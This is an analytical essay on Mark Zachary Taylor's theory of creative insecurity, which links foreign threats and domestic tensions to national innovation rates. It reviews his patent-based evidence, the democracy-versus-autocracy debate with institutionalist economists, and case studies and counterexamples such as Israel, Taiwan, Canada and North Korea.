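# Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of creative insecurity: foreign threats, democracy and national innovation

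## What is creative insecurity, and what puzzle is it meant to solve?

Creative insecurity is a political science theory by Mark Zachary Taylor, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, about why some countries produce far more new technology than others. Most political economists look for the answer in domestic institutions, meaning a country's lasting rules and policies, such as democracy, free markets, patent law and public research funding. In *The Politics of Innovation*, Taylor (2016) argues that no institution or combination of institutions determines how innovative a country is. On Taylor's account, the deciding factor is whether a country's leaders have more to fear from foreign rivals than from domestic ones. Leaders who do will pay for science and technology and override the people who stand to lose from it.

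Taylor first trained as a physicist, at Berkeley. On the podcast unSILOed in 2022 (*Episode 198*), he recalled how much politics influenced which questions physicists asked and which laboratories got money. He earned a doctorate in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2006 and joined Georgia Tech the next year. The book won the 2017 Don K. Price Award, which a section of the American Political Science Association gives to the best book on science, technology and politics. According to Taylor's curriculum vitae (2025), it was also a finalist for the association's Woodrow Wilson Foundation Award.

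### The puzzle

The book opens with Cardwell's law, named after the British historian of technology Donald Cardwell, which holds that no nation stays highly creative for long. One country leads for a while, then slackens, and another takes its place. A theory of innovation therefore has to explain how countries lose the lead as well as how they gain it, which is hard to do with institutions that last for generations.

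Taylor (2007), in *National innovation rates*, found some of this movement when he compared the relative standing of 74 countries in the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Japan, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and South Korea were among those that gained most. Switzerland, Sweden, Britain, Germany and France lost ground, though the Swiss, Swedes and Germans remained among the world's most innovative peoples. Most of the 74 countries hardly moved, but twenty years is a short time in which to look for Cardwell's law.

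The leaders also have little in common. In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, the slides for a 2018 keynote lecture, Taylor pairs each obvious explanation with a country: military strength with the United States, size with Japan, scarce labour and raw materials with Switzerland, free-riding with Canada, and culture with Sweden. Each explanation is somewhat plausible for its own country but fits the others poorly. Switzerland and Sweden are small, and Japan was not a great military power after 1945. Taiwan and Israel moved towards the front within a few decades. A change in size cannot explain so quick a rise, and culture usually changes more slowly.

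### Measuring how innovative a country is

Taylor defines innovation as both the discovery and development of new technology and the adaptation of established technology to a new use or setting (quoted by Mark Robbins in Queen's Policy Review's *Security and Insecurity*, 2018). A country's national innovation rate is how much innovation it produces relative to its size over a period of years.

Researchers usually measure innovation by patents. A patent is a temporary legal monopoly on an invention, which an examiner grants only if the invention is new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person. Counting patents is a poor measure because most cover minor improvements, while a few cover inventions that start whole industries. Raw counts also track a country's research inputs, such as spending, more closely than its research output. Taylor therefore uses citation-weighted patents. Each new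 patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so an important invention collects citations for years, sometimes hundreds, while a trivial one collects few or none.

Weighting patents by citations can change which country ranks as more innovative. Suppose two countries each have a million people. Country A takes out 100 patents, and each is later cited twice. Country B takes out only 60, of which 50 are cited once each and 10 are cited 40 times each. A has more patents, but B has 50 + 400 = 450 citations to A's 200, so B is more than twice as innovative by this measure.

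There is decent evidence that citations track a patent's importance. Taylor points to research linking heavily cited patents to a higher market value for the companies that held them and to the inventors' own estimates of what the inventions were worth. But some inventions can't be patented, firms keep others secret, and the tendency to patent differs between industries and countries. Taylor advises using the measure for whole countries over long periods, never for comparing single firms from year to year, and checking it against scientific publications and high-technology exports.

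Patent data can miss two kinds of innovation that matter especially for this theory. Patents reward novelty, so they tend to miss the adaptation of existing technology, which Taylor's definition includes and which countries do a lot of when they are catching up. Threatened countries also have good reason to keep their military inventions out of a public register. This secrecy should make them look less innovative than they are, which would bias patent data against Taylor's theory.

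### From foreign threat to new technology

The mechanism starts from the familiar economic argument that private firms do less research than would be good for the country. Once an idea is known, others can use it without paying and without using it up, so a firm that funds research may lose the profits to competitors. Research is also risky, and outsiders find it hard to judge. Economists call such problems market failures, and governments' standard remedies include patents, research subsidies, public education and universities.

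Taylor thinks these remedies are only half of what a country needs. The other half is repairing network failures, which are missing connections between scientists, firms, investors and foreign experts that keep knowledge from reaching people who could use it. Much technical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have to learn it by working beside someone who has it because no manual can teach it. It spreads when students train abroad, when engineers visit foreign plants or emigrate, and when a more advanced foreign company builds a factory or a laboratory. A country can have strong patents and well-funded laboratories and still innovate little if its engineers never meet anyone who could finance or sell what they make.

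Governments can make both kinds of repair in many ways. Studies of the United States after the Second World War credit military procurement, strict antitrust enforcement, small firms and universities. Studies of Japan in the same period credit government control over trade and investment, cooperative labour relations and particular management techniques. The two lists hardly overlap, which is largely why Taylor doubts that there is a single correct set of institutions.

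Taylor gives a political explanation for why some countries adopt none of these remedies, even though so many of them work. Universities and subsidies cost money now, and the return comes years later, often to somebody else. New technology also takes wealth and power from people whose skills, factories or land it makes less valuable, which gives them strong reasons to lobby, strike or capture the ministry that writes the rules. This may also help explain Cardwell's law. Once a new industry is established, its owners and workers want to keep it, so a leading country gains more defenders of the status quo as it succeeds.

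An external threat makes it more dangerous for a country to block innovation. If the threat is military, innovation lets the country build its own weapons. If it is economic, for example because the country must import its food and fuel, innovation earns the foreign currency to pay for them or makes it possible to produce substitutes at home. Interest groups that would otherwise fight a new research programme may accept it when the alternative is defeat or national bankruptcy, and leaders who would otherwise appease those groups have a reason to stand up to them. An unsigned blog review of Taylor's book, *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), quotes him as writing that external threats "can counteract the domestic distributional politics that cause S&T stagnation", where S&T means science and technology.

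The theory requires a threat serious enough to discipline domestic politics but slow enough to leave time for research. The same review points out that an imminent attack would push all available resources into immediate defence, leaving little for research that would take a decade to produce results. Robbins likewise reads the theory as being about hostility that falls short of war. The theory does not define in advance where this range of threats begins and ends.

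Taylor's formal definition sets the foreign danger against the domestic one. A country is creatively insecure when its leaders are "perceiving more threats from external hazards than from domestic rivals", in the wording that the blog review quotes, and the size of the insecurity is the difference between the two:

creative insecurity = external threat − domestic tension

Domestic tension here means conflict inside a country over wealth and power, along economic, ethnic, regional or cultural lines. Some invented scores, each from 0 to 10, show what the subtraction does:

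| Invented country | External threat | Domestic tension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| B | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The theory predicts that A will innovate most, then C, then B. B faces twice the foreign danger that C does but should still innovate less, because B's leaders are busy with enemies at home. A country that innovates little despite foreign threats therefore refutes Taylor's theory only if it also has little conflict at home.

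Subtracting one score from the other gives the same result for a country scoring 9 and 8 as for one scoring 2 and 1, although the first is in turmoil and the second is nearly at peace. Nothing in the mechanism explains why they should innovate alike. Taylor's scoring of real countries also leaves out the overall level of threat, since it places each country on a single scale of threat balance from 1 (strongly domestic) to 5 (strongly external).

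The word "perceiving" in the definition also matters, because leaders respond to the danger they believe they face, whatever the real danger is. This is psychologically sensible, but it makes the theory harder to check. A historian needs evidence of leaders' fears other than the science policies those fears are supposed to explain.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Taylor's argument contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The least controversial, which Taylor has never denied, is that domestic institutions influence innovation. In *Conclusion*, the closing essay of a special issue of *Review of Policy Research*, Taylor (2009) sums up the contributors' findings by saying that institutions "influence but do not determine" innovation.

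Taylor's negative claim is that institutions do not determine whether a country innovates. He usually puts this as the claim that no institution is necessary for innovation and none is sufficient to guarantee it. His claim about regime type follows from this. Democracy is not necessary for innovation, so an autocracy can in principle reach the technological frontier.

This claim is weaker than it sounds. Smoking is the main cause of lung cancer even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Similarly, democracy could raise the innovation rate of nearly every country that adopted it, and Taylor's claim would still hold as long as a few autocracies innovated a lot and a few democracies innovated little. A finding that democracies innovate more on average would count only against a stronger thesis, that institutions have no causal force of their own. Taylor sometimes comes close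 to that thesis. The 2007 paper concludes that institutions are not causal "in-and-of themselves", but the same sentence then falls back on the point about necessary and sufficient causes. Georgia Tech's publicity page for the book *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) describes institutions and policies as "tools, not causal forces", without that qualification.

Taylor's positive claim is that politics, and in particular the balance between foreign threats and domestic tensions, determines whether a country adopts any workable set of institutions and networks. This does not follow from his negative claim that institutions fail to explain who innovates, because wealth, location or luck might explain it as well as fear does. The positive claim also still gives institutions a causal role. If a threatened government innovates by founding universities and sending students abroad, the threat leads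 to innovation through those universities and students, and it would presumably have no such effect in a country that did neither.

### Where the theory came from

Years before he proposed creative insecurity, Taylor argued in his 2006 MIT dissertation, *The political economy of technological innovation*, that there was little overall evidence for institutional explanations of national innovation. He proposed explaining it instead by a country's relationships with the leading innovators, through imports of machinery, foreign investment and study abroad.

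The following year Taylor tested the idea by combining four measures of a country's ties to the United States: science and engineering students at American universities, imports of American capital goods, and direct investment in each direction. Countries with stronger ties innovated more in almost every version of the analysis. Taylor presented this as a preliminary test, and it left open why some countries choose to build these ties. He also noted in passing that many of the most innovative countries, including Japan, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, had close military as well as economic ties with the United States.

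By 2009 Taylor had come to believe that the ties, like institutions, influenced innovation without determining it. He saw both as products of political bargains that nobody had properly studied. One of his questions for future research was how domestic and foreign threats to the survival of political elites affect national innovation rates, which is the question creative insecurity tries to answer. He took it up in a 2012 article in *Security Studies*, "Toward an International Relations Theory of National Innovation Rates", and the book followed in 2016.

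The 2009 essay acknowledges that others had reached parts of the answer first. Richard Doner, Allen Hicken and Bryan Ritchie, writing in the same special issue, attributed a country's willingness to accept technological disruption to external threats to the state's survival and the domestic resources it had to meet them. The essay also credits the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson with similar findings in work from 2006. Their later book, *Why Nations Fail*, is one of the main targets of *The Politics of Innovation*.

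## Does democracy make a country more innovative?

The view that Taylor attacks goes back to the economic historian Douglass North. In 1973 North and Robert Thomas argued that technological progress depends on property rights and on efficient markets for trading them, because few people will put money into a risky invention if somebody else can take the proceeds. Since property rights depend on the government that enforces them, North later added that the political system must also be efficient, by which he meant democratic.

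Acemoglu and Robinson, with the economist Simon Johnson, developed this into an explanation of why rulers block technology that would make their country richer. Suppose a railway would enrich merchants and weaken the landowners who rule. The merchants could offer the landowners a share of the profits in return for their consent. But once the merchants are powerful, nobody can make them pay, so landowners who foresee this will forbid the railway. The merchants, in turn, can't rely on a ruler's promise not to seize the finished railway. Economists call this inability to make binding promises a commitment problem. As Taylor reads them, the three economists treat property rights, free markets and competitive democracy as the solution, and as essential for long-run growth based on technology.

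Taylor agrees with the institutionalists that people who stand to lose from new technology obstruct it. But they think rules that bind whoever holds power overcome this obstruction, while he thinks fear of foreign threats does.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. MIT, where Acemoglu and Johnson teach, summarized their research as showing that democracies with the rule of law and individual rights have spurred greater economic activity over the last 500 years. The Stockholm School of Economics extended this conclusion to innovation in *Nobel laureates show how democracy drives economic growth* (2024). According to its summary, autocracies may do well for a while, but democracies lay the groundwork for long-term success.

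### Democracies that innovate little

Taylor's simplest test is to look for countries that have been democratic for a long time and still innovate little. He uses Polity, a dataset that scores governments from −10 (fully autocratic) to +10 (fully democratic), and counts a country as a strong, durable democracy if it had scored 8 or more for at least thirty continuous years by 2014. In the 2018 lecture Taylor listed twenty such countries that had not become top competitors in science and technology:

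| Taylor's income group | Taylor's rating | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor innovator | Botswana, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Mauritius |
| Middle | Poor innovator | Argentina, Brazil, Cyprus, Greece, Jamaica, Portugal, Spain, Trinidad, Uruguay |
| Wealthy | Mid-level innovator | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Italy, New Zealand, Norway |

El Salvador and India are weaker examples. El Salvador only just reaches thirty years and spent the first eight in a civil war, while India is poor enough that low innovation per person would be expected. The wealthy countries are stronger examples, especially New Zealand, which by Taylor's dating has been a strong democracy since 1877 and also has secure property rights and open markets.

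Countries that changed their institutions are even more informative, because comparing a country with its own past holds its size, location and much of its culture fixed. Spain went from a dictatorship to a competitive, market-oriented democracy and gave its regions considerable power, but its innovation rate relative to the world average changed by only −0.01 per cent between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Portugal democratized in the mid-1970s and freed its markets, but its innovation rate stayed essentially flat until 1995. Both countries are still among the poor innovators in the 2018 lecture, so the early cutoff in Taylor's data does not fully explain these results.

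These cases show that democracy is not sufficient for innovation, but it may still have had an effect in Spain and Portugal, since nobody knows how either would have done under continued dictatorship. We also can't judge whether democracies do better or worse than other countries by looking only at disappointing democracies.

### Autocracies at the frontier

Taylor also argues that a country can innovate without democracy. His main examples are Taiwan and South Korea, which innovated a lot as autocracies. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987 and one-party rule until 1991. Autocrats and military dictators ruled South Korea until its first democratic elections in 1987. In both countries, citation-weighted patents began to surge before autocratic rule ended, so democracy cannot have started the surge.

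Japan and Israel also fit poorly with simple institutional explanations of innovation. According to Taylor, Japan's democratic and market institutions fluctuated over the twentieth century while its innovation rose steadily. Israel was always democratic, but its government intervened more in the economy between 1970 and 1980, through subsidies and transfers, and innovation still rose.

Taiwan and South Korea both became democracies partway through their rise. They show that an autocracy can start to catch up quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that it can stay at the frontier for decades. There is less foreign technology left to learn from at the frontier, and Acemoglu and his colleagues would expect autocracies to start struggling there. Singapore is a better case for Taylor because the same party has governed it since independence, and the 2018 lecture lists it among the rapid innovators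 with Taiwan, South Korea, Israel and Finland. But it is a city-state of a few million people, and I would be surprised if many institutionalists gave up their view because of it.

Taylor's own data also contain a good deal of support for the institutionalists. His 2007 graphs of innovation cover 21 countries, all industrialized democracies, so they cannot show how autocracies compare. A footnote lists the four others that innovated at a comparable level between 1975 and 1995, all of which belong in the middle group: the Soviet Union and then Russia, South Africa, Hungary and Hong Kong. About a hundred countries took out ten patents or fewer over the whole period. Most countries in Africa, Latin America and the former communist bloc show very little innovation, and Taylor grants that weak democracy, poorly working markets and insecure property rights could well explain this.

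| | Innovated a lot | Innovated little |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic throughout | United States, Switzerland, Sweden, Canada | Spain after 1978, New Zealand, India |
| Autocratic when innovation took off, or throughout | Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore | Much of Africa and the communist bloc |

One clear case in the top right of this table and one in the bottom left are enough to establish Taylor's negative claim. Judging whether democracy helps on average requires knowing how many countries fall in each of the four cells and how else those countries differ.

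### What the regressions hold constant

Taylor's regressions address this average effect. A regression estimates how much innovation differs between countries that differ in one respect, such as democracy, while holding other measured differences constant. The estimate is called a coefficient, and it is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

Taylor's regressions included both his measure of ties to the United States and the usual measures of institutions. Ties predicted innovation reliably. The coefficients on democracy were generally small and often statistically insignificant, whether he used Polity, the ratings of the advocacy group Freedom House, or an index of how many bodies can veto policy. The coefficients on economic freedom were somewhat larger but also often insignificant.

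Innovation might lead to ties, because innovative countries attract American investors and can afford to send students abroad. Taylor tried to rule this out by measuring ties several years before innovation and controlling for past innovation, and the result held. Countries close to the United States might also file more American patents without being more innovative. But European patent data closely matched the American data, and the results were similar when he added scientific publications and high-technology exports, or counted investment and capital goods from all countries.

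A subtler problem is that democracy might work through the ties. A democracy may let its students leave more freely, and foreign firms may trust its courts. In that case a regression that holds ties constant removes part of the effect it is trying to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra point of democracy raises innovation directly by 1 and also adds 3 units of foreign ties, each of which raises innovation by 2:

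total effect of democracy = 1 + (3 × 2) = 7

A regression that holds ties constant would report an effect of 1. One that leaves them out would report 7.

Taylor has a fairly good answer to this. The coefficients on institutions changed little when he dropped ties from the regressions, whereas in the invented example the coefficient would jump from 1 to 7. He also tested directly whether institutions predict ties, and found significant but small links that varied with the period and a country's level of development. Research he cites suggests that only quite dysfunctional institutions seriously interfere with foreign trade and investment. Taylor says his tests are simple and do not fully resolve the issue, which seems right. They make it unlikely that democracy has a large effect that works mostly through these ties, but it could still work through income or education, which researchers often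 hold constant as well. And a coefficient that is "often insignificant" may reflect either a small effect or noisy data.

### Decentralized government and free markets

Taylor ran similar tests on two other institutional theories. *Political decentralization and technological innovation* (Taylor 2007) tested the idea that spreading power across regions or branches of government encourages experiments and makes it harder for any one interest group to block change. He used three measures of innovation, four of decentralization and more than a dozen control variables, and found only one significant effect, which was small, inconsistent and limited to the wealthiest countries. In a comparison of 45 countries, only Taiwan and South Korea rose markedly in both decentralization and innovation. Much of the "decentralization" in that comparison was a move from autocracy or one-party rule to multi-party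 democracy, so the comparison also tests democratization. Case studies of electric power and blood products in five countries found no systematic effect on innovation either, though new technology spread more slowly in the centralized states.

The other theory, varieties of capitalism, comes from the political scientists Peter Hall and David Soskice. They argued in 2001 that economies that rely heavily on markets, like the American one, produce radical innovations, while economies that rely more on coordination between firms, banks and unions, like the German one, produce incremental ones. Their patent evidence covered four years and two countries. Taylor used twenty years of citation-weighted patents for all the countries in the theory and found that the two groups innovated at about the same average rate. The only market economy in Hall and Soskice's patent evidence was the United States,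 which is an outlier by almost any measure.

These null results matter more to the debate than the counterexamples do, because few institutionalists hold that any one institution is strictly necessary or sufficient for innovation. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, for example, grants that decentralization is neither, but still thinks that some of it is probably desirable. The lack of an average effect across many countries is a problem for his view, whereas a single centralized country that innovates a lot is not.

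### Can an institution matter without being a cause?

*International Linkages and National Innovation Rates* (Taylor, 2009) denies that institutions determine innovation and goes further, describing institutions and foreign ties as "effects, not causes". But an effect can also be a cause. A drought may lead a village to dig a well, which then waters the crops. A well dug for some other reason would water them too.

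If institutions are not causes in their own right, democracy or a patent office should do little for innovation in any country that adopts it without the political will to innovate, perhaps because interest groups would soon capture it. This position is coherent, and Spain and Portugal fit it, but two countries are weak evidence for such a general claim. A more direct test would compare democracy's effect on innovation in countries that face serious foreign threats with its effect in countries that do not.

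Puente and Schneider (2020), who reviewed Taylor's book alongside four other books in *Business and development*, think both sides pay too little attention to how businesses organize and behave. They want to move away from explanations based on state capacity and from institutionalist work that studies rules instead of organizations. Taylor's regressions compare whole countries, so they can't show whether differences between firms explain more than institutions or ties do.

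### The dispute over growth

Most of the recent debate is about economic growth. Growth is only a rough measure of innovation, since a poor country can grow for decades by building roads and copying foreign machines. But Taylor and the institutionalists agree that new technology drives growth in the long run.

Soon after the 2024 Nobel prize, Taylor published "Democracy Is Unfortunately Not Essential to Economic Growth" in *The Atlantic*. The title means that democracy isn't necessary for growth, while the best-known evidence on the other side concerns democracy's average effect, so both could be right. That evidence comes from Acemoglu and Robinson with the economists Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo. They report, in the extract in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, that democracy increases growth, and they find no sign that it does so only in countries that are already developed.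 Civil liberties seemed to matter most, and democracy also had positive effects on economic reform, private investment and the capacity of government. Earlier studies had found at best weak evidence that democracy causes growth, even though democracies are much richer than other countries, as Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) noted.

Economists have also criticized the older research on which Acemoglu's reputation rests. Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, defended Acemoglu against a critical article in *The Economist*, but agreed that a famous 2001 paper by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used poor data and that its results depended heavily on questionable ways of filling gaps. The later work on democracy is a separate study, so it does not necessarily share these problems.

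Recent assessments still mostly favour democracy. *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, concludes from a broad survey of research that democracies generally sustain growth, while autocracies sometimes grow faster but are more volatile and manipulate their data. The Atlantic Council's *Democracy is losing ground. The economic case for it is not* (2026) also argues that countries that democratize grow more over time.

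The main dissenter, Narita (2025), finds in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* that democracy has reduced growth since 2000. Manipulated statistics are unlikely to explain this result, because it also appears in satellite measurements of light at night, which governments cannot easily fake. Narita attributes the effect to many electoral democracies turning to populism and protectionism, which weaken trade and investment. Taylor measured countries' foreign ties largely by trade and investment, and found that institutions had little to do with those ties. If Narita is right, democracy now weakens them.

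## Do countries that face foreign threats innovate more?

To test whether foreign threats lead to innovation, Taylor has to score how much leaders fear foreign rivals compared with domestic ones. Nobody records this directly, so he infers it from conditions that ought to produce such fears. In the 2018 lecture Taylor listed six:

| Condition | Foreign threats weigh more | Domestic tensions weigh more |
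|---|---|---|
| Labour strikes | Fewer | More |
| Economic inequality | Lower | Higher |
| Imported share of food and energy | Higher | Lower |
| Recent history of foreign conflict | Longer | Shorter |
| Recent civil war | No | Yes |
| Military dictatorship that defends the status quo and opposes science | | Yes |

Most of these measures are sensible. Dependence on imports is a form of economic threat, and strikes are a visible sign of conflict over who gets what. Anyone can look up most of the figures, which limits how far Taylor can adjust the scores to fit his theory.

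But only two of the six conditions concern the outside world. A country with few strikes, little inequality and no civil war will score towards the external end of the scale even if all its neighbours are friendly. Equality might help innovation for reasons unrelated to foreign threats, such as more children getting a decent education. So threat balance could correlate with innovation even if foreign threats had no effect on it.

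The last condition is more worrying, because a regime that opposes science will innovate little almost by definition. Counting that hostility as a sign of domestic tension therefore builds part of the result into the score. The qualification also means that South Korea's generals, who promoted technology, do not count as a sign of tension.

### What the comparisons across countries show

Taylor's main chart plots threat balance against the innovation rate for 34 countries, most of them rich or middle-income, over 1970–2010. South Africa is the only African country and Hungary the only one from the former Soviet bloc. China and the Soviet Union are missing, as are India, Pakistan, Egypt and Iran, all of which have fought wars with their neighbours. Their domestic tensions might well be high enough to explain why most of them innovated little, but the chart can't show this. It also gives each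 country a single score for all forty years, even though Taiwan and South Korea changed enormously in that time.

Another chart in the lecture covers only foreign threats. It sorts military disputes into five levels (no military action, a threat to use force, a display of force, the use of force, and war) and gives each level's correlation with innovation between 1975 and 1995. Taylor summarizes the chart as showing that countries facing greater external threats tend to have higher innovation rates.

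A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and its square is the share of the differences in innovation between countries that one measure can account for. The scale on Taylor's chart stops at 0.35, and even a correlation that high would account for only about an eighth of the differences (0.35² ≈ 0.12). That is respectable for one measure, given how complicated innovation is, but it falls far short of showing that threats are the deciding factor. Taylor could reasonably reply that disputes capture only half of creative insecurity, and that subtracting domestic tension should improve the fit.

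Disputes are also a poor measure of foreign threat, because they include those a country starts itself. Mark Robbins notes in Queen's Policy Review that Taylor counts more than 150 militarized disputes involving the United States between 1970 and 2012. Robbins finds it hard to see how a geographically isolated country with the world's most powerful military faced a strong geopolitical threat.

### Israel, Taiwan, Ireland and Mexico

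Unlike a single score per country, case studies can show whether the threat came before the innovation. Taylor's book follows four countries in detail. According to the unsigned blog review *The Politics of Innovation*, he regards these case studies as "plausibility probes" (checks on whether the theory could be right) rather than definitive tests.

Israel had faced hostile neighbours since 1948, but in 1967 it also lost its main arms supplier when France stopped selling it weapons. In the late 1960s the Israeli government created elite science and technology units in the military. Taylor described what followed at *The Politics of Innovation*, a 2018 event at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Private companies sprang up, often with government grants. Business leaders spent time in government and then returned to business, which built trust between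 the two, and the government helped firms find partners in the United States. By the 1990s Israel was among the leading countries on NASDAQ, an American stock exchange that lists many technology companies.

Taiwan's story is similar, though the danger from mainland China was arguably worst in the 1950s, when Chinese artillery shelled islands that Taiwan held, but the United States guaranteed Taiwan's defence at the time. Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and American diplomatic recognition in 1979, and the defence treaty lapsed a year later. In the 1970s the government also founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute, which brought semiconductor technology from the United States, and in 1980 it opened a science park at Hsinchu. Patenting surged before Taiwan democratized.

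The timing in both countries fits the theory, but it also suggests a narrower explanation. Both had lived with dangerous neighbours for decades, but they began to build their own technology in earnest when they could no longer count on others to protect or arm them.

Ireland faced a moderate level of threat, with no enemy comparable to Israel's or Taiwan's. From the late 1950s it opened its economy and attracted a great deal of American investment, but in Taylor's data it remained a mid-level innovator. This is a problem for his earlier theory that ties to the leading innovator explain innovation, because Ireland had strong ties but its innovation did not grow as Taiwan's did. Something else seems to be necessary, and fear of foreign threats is one candidate.

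Mexico is Taylor's example of a country whose leaders worry mostly about enemies at home, and it innovates little by any measure. It also produces its own oil, so for much of the period it had less need to earn foreign currency through new industries. In 1982 Mexico faced a severe economic threat from abroad when it ran out of foreign currency and could not pay its foreign debts. This was close to the kind of threat that, in Taylor's theory, pushes leaders towards innovation, but no surge followed. Taylor could plausibly answer that the debt crisis also made domestic conflict worse. But if an economic shock raises both the foreign threat and the domestic conflict that Taylor subtracts from it, his theory needs a way to predict which will rise more.

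Comparing four countries can't establish much, because they also differ in income, schooling and location. Taylor agrees that the theory needs more case studies, including some of moderate innovators and of countries that failed.

### Countries that fit less easily

Sweden and Switzerland rank among the world's most innovative countries, though neither has fought a foreign war since the Napoleonic era. A defender of the theory can point out that both stayed outside the Cold War alliances and relied on conscript armies, that Sweden built its own fighter aircraft, and that Switzerland has to import raw materials and much of its food. This might explain why they became so innovative, but it does less to explain why both lost ground between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, even though the Soviet threat lasted for nearly the whole period and Sweden was hunting suspected Soviet submarines off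 its coast.

Canada is a harder case for Taylor's theory. It exports food and energy, and the United States protects it. In the same decades it faced a separatist movement in Quebec strong enough to force independence referendums in 1980 and 1995. These conditions should push Canada towards the domestic end of Taylor's scale. Yet Canada is in his top group of innovators, and in a 2007 paper Taylor found that its relative position improved considerably between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Canada's close ties to American science and industry explain this better than fear of foreign threats does.

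Taylor has suggested that a foreign threat held back innovation in Finland. At the 2018 event he said that Finland may have chosen not to innovate during the Cold War to keep the peace, because too much economic disruption could have had dire consequences. After the Cold War, Finland wanted to compete economically and began to focus on innovation.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. In Taylor's own data, Finland is among the countries that gained most between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, mostly during the Cold War. The explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, because a threat can now account for either more innovation or less. Taylor might have a stronger case by arguing that Finland faced an ordinary economic threat when it lost much of its Soviet trade in 1991 and fell into a deep recession. That would help explain Finland's progress in the later 1990s, but not its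 earlier gains.

The Soviet Union faced about as severe a foreign threat as any country has and responded with an enormous scientific effort, but it was only a mid-level innovator in Taylor's data. This is weak evidence either way, though it appears to count against the theory. Soviet inventors had little reason to seek American patents and the state kept its military work secret, so the data probably understate Soviet innovation. Soviet leaders also feared their own population and one another, which would lower the country's threat balance. Without a threat-balance score for the Soviet Union, nobody can say whether the theory predicted its result.

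Robbins proposes Turkey as a counterexample because it had strong foreign threats and overwhelming internal coherence but innovated little. This is not very convincing, since Turkey's military overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, street violence killed thousands of people in the late 1970s, and a Kurdish insurgency began in 1984. Robbins also lists Iraq before 2003, Iran and Libya, whose rulers had plenty to fear at home too. His example of North Korea is harder for Taylor to explain. North Korea has been hostile to far stronger countries for seventy years and shows few signs of organized domestic opposition, yet it has developed almost no civilian technology of its own, despite building nuclear weapons and missiles. Taylor's account of networks could explain this, since North Korea is cut off from nearly all the foreign experts and companies it could learn from, but that would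 mean fear of foreign threats is not sufficient for innovation.

### Later tests of threats and alliances

Two later studies used regressions to test the role of international security. One is "Innovation and Alliances" (2017), by Jon Schmid, Matthew Brummer and Taylor. According to Georgia Tech's *Taylor and Schmid's New Publication in the Review of Policy Research* (2017), countries that ally militarily with the United States innovate more across their economies, but not more in military technology. The study suggests that an alliance may substitute for being at the frontier of weapons technology.

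A link between American alliances and greater innovation seems to conflict with the theory of creative insecurity, because an alliance should make a country's leaders feel safer and give them less reason to pay for research. If allies do innovate more, it is probably because alliances bring trade, training and contact with American engineers. The link may also partly reflect which allies the United States chose, since many were already industrial powers.

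*Innovation and Threats* (Brummer 2022) compared countries' threat environments with their national innovation rates and found that threats had a positive effect, which held across different specifications and periods. Highly threatened countries also tended to innovate at the frontier of defence technology, whereas allied countries did not. This may be because allies can buy American weapons, while countries without reliable protectors have to make their own, as Israel and Taiwan did. Military secrecy biases patent data against this finding, so it is stronger than it looks.

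Both studies have counterparts in Brummer's doctoral dissertation at the University of Tokyo, *International Relations and National Innovation* (2020). Brummer measured innovation by citation-weighted patents per person and military innovation by weapons patents. His indicators of alliance were joint military exercises, official military visits and alliance with the United States. He measured threats by a general threat score for 1974–2001 and by counts of international crises and of militarized disputes for 1974–2008.

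The crisis data, from the International Crisis Behavior project, come closest to Taylor's definition because they are based on what leaders perceived, which trade figures and strike counts are not. The project records a crisis when a country's leaders perceive a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. The data therefore cover sudden dangers, while Taylor's theory is about dangers slow enough to leave time for research.

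Brummer's threat measures cover only foreign threats, not the domestic tensions that Taylor weighs against them. A positive effect of threats supports Taylor's view that foreign danger matters, but it doesn't show that domestic tension cancels it, which is the more distinctive part of the theory. Aum and Wang (2024), in *Insecurity and Ambition*, examined the balance between the two, but only for China. A robustly positive effect can also be small. The dissertation nevertheless concludes that rivalry between states matters more for national innovation than domestic institutions do, a comparison that depends on the sizes of the two effects and on how well each is measured.

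### Does the threat cause the innovation?

Robbins argues that Taylor may have reversed cause and effect. A country with its internal affairs in order becomes innovative and strong, then projects power abroad, which draws it into disputes. Innovation can also provoke rivals directly, because a country that is building better weapons alarms its neighbours.

Brummer's dissertation supports part of this worry. Its last set of regressions treats threats, alliances and innovation as influencing one another, and finds that they do. Some invented numbers show how much this can distort a simple comparison. Suppose that each extra unit of threat adds 0.5 units of innovation, and each extra unit of innovation alarms rivals enough to add 0.4 units of threat. One country has better universities, which give it 10 extra units of innovation to begin with. Writing I for its extra innovation and T for its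 extra threat:

I = 10 + 0.5T and T = 0.4I, so I = 12.5 and T = 5

This country has 5 more units of threat and 12.5 more units of innovation than an otherwise identical one, so each unit of threat would seem to add 2.5 units of innovation, when it actually adds 0.5. Measuring threats several years before innovation, as Brummer also did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because rivalries and good universities both last for decades.

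Hindsight is a separate problem that affects the case studies most. According to the blog review, historians may disagree about how intense a threat was at any given time. Someone who already knows that Taiwan became a leader in semiconductors will naturally see its leaders in the 1970s as frightened of the outside world. The same person might read equally frightened speeches from a country that stagnated as an attempt to distract from trouble at home.

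The theory also implies that threats should stop helping beyond some point, because a country under imminent attack puts everything into immediate defence. Yet Taylor makes no exception for war when he summarizes the dispute data. Both could be right if a war lasting weeks is a sign of a decades-long rivalry that drives research. But a regression that fits a straight line through all levels of threat would miss a turning point, and might understate the benefit of moderate threats.

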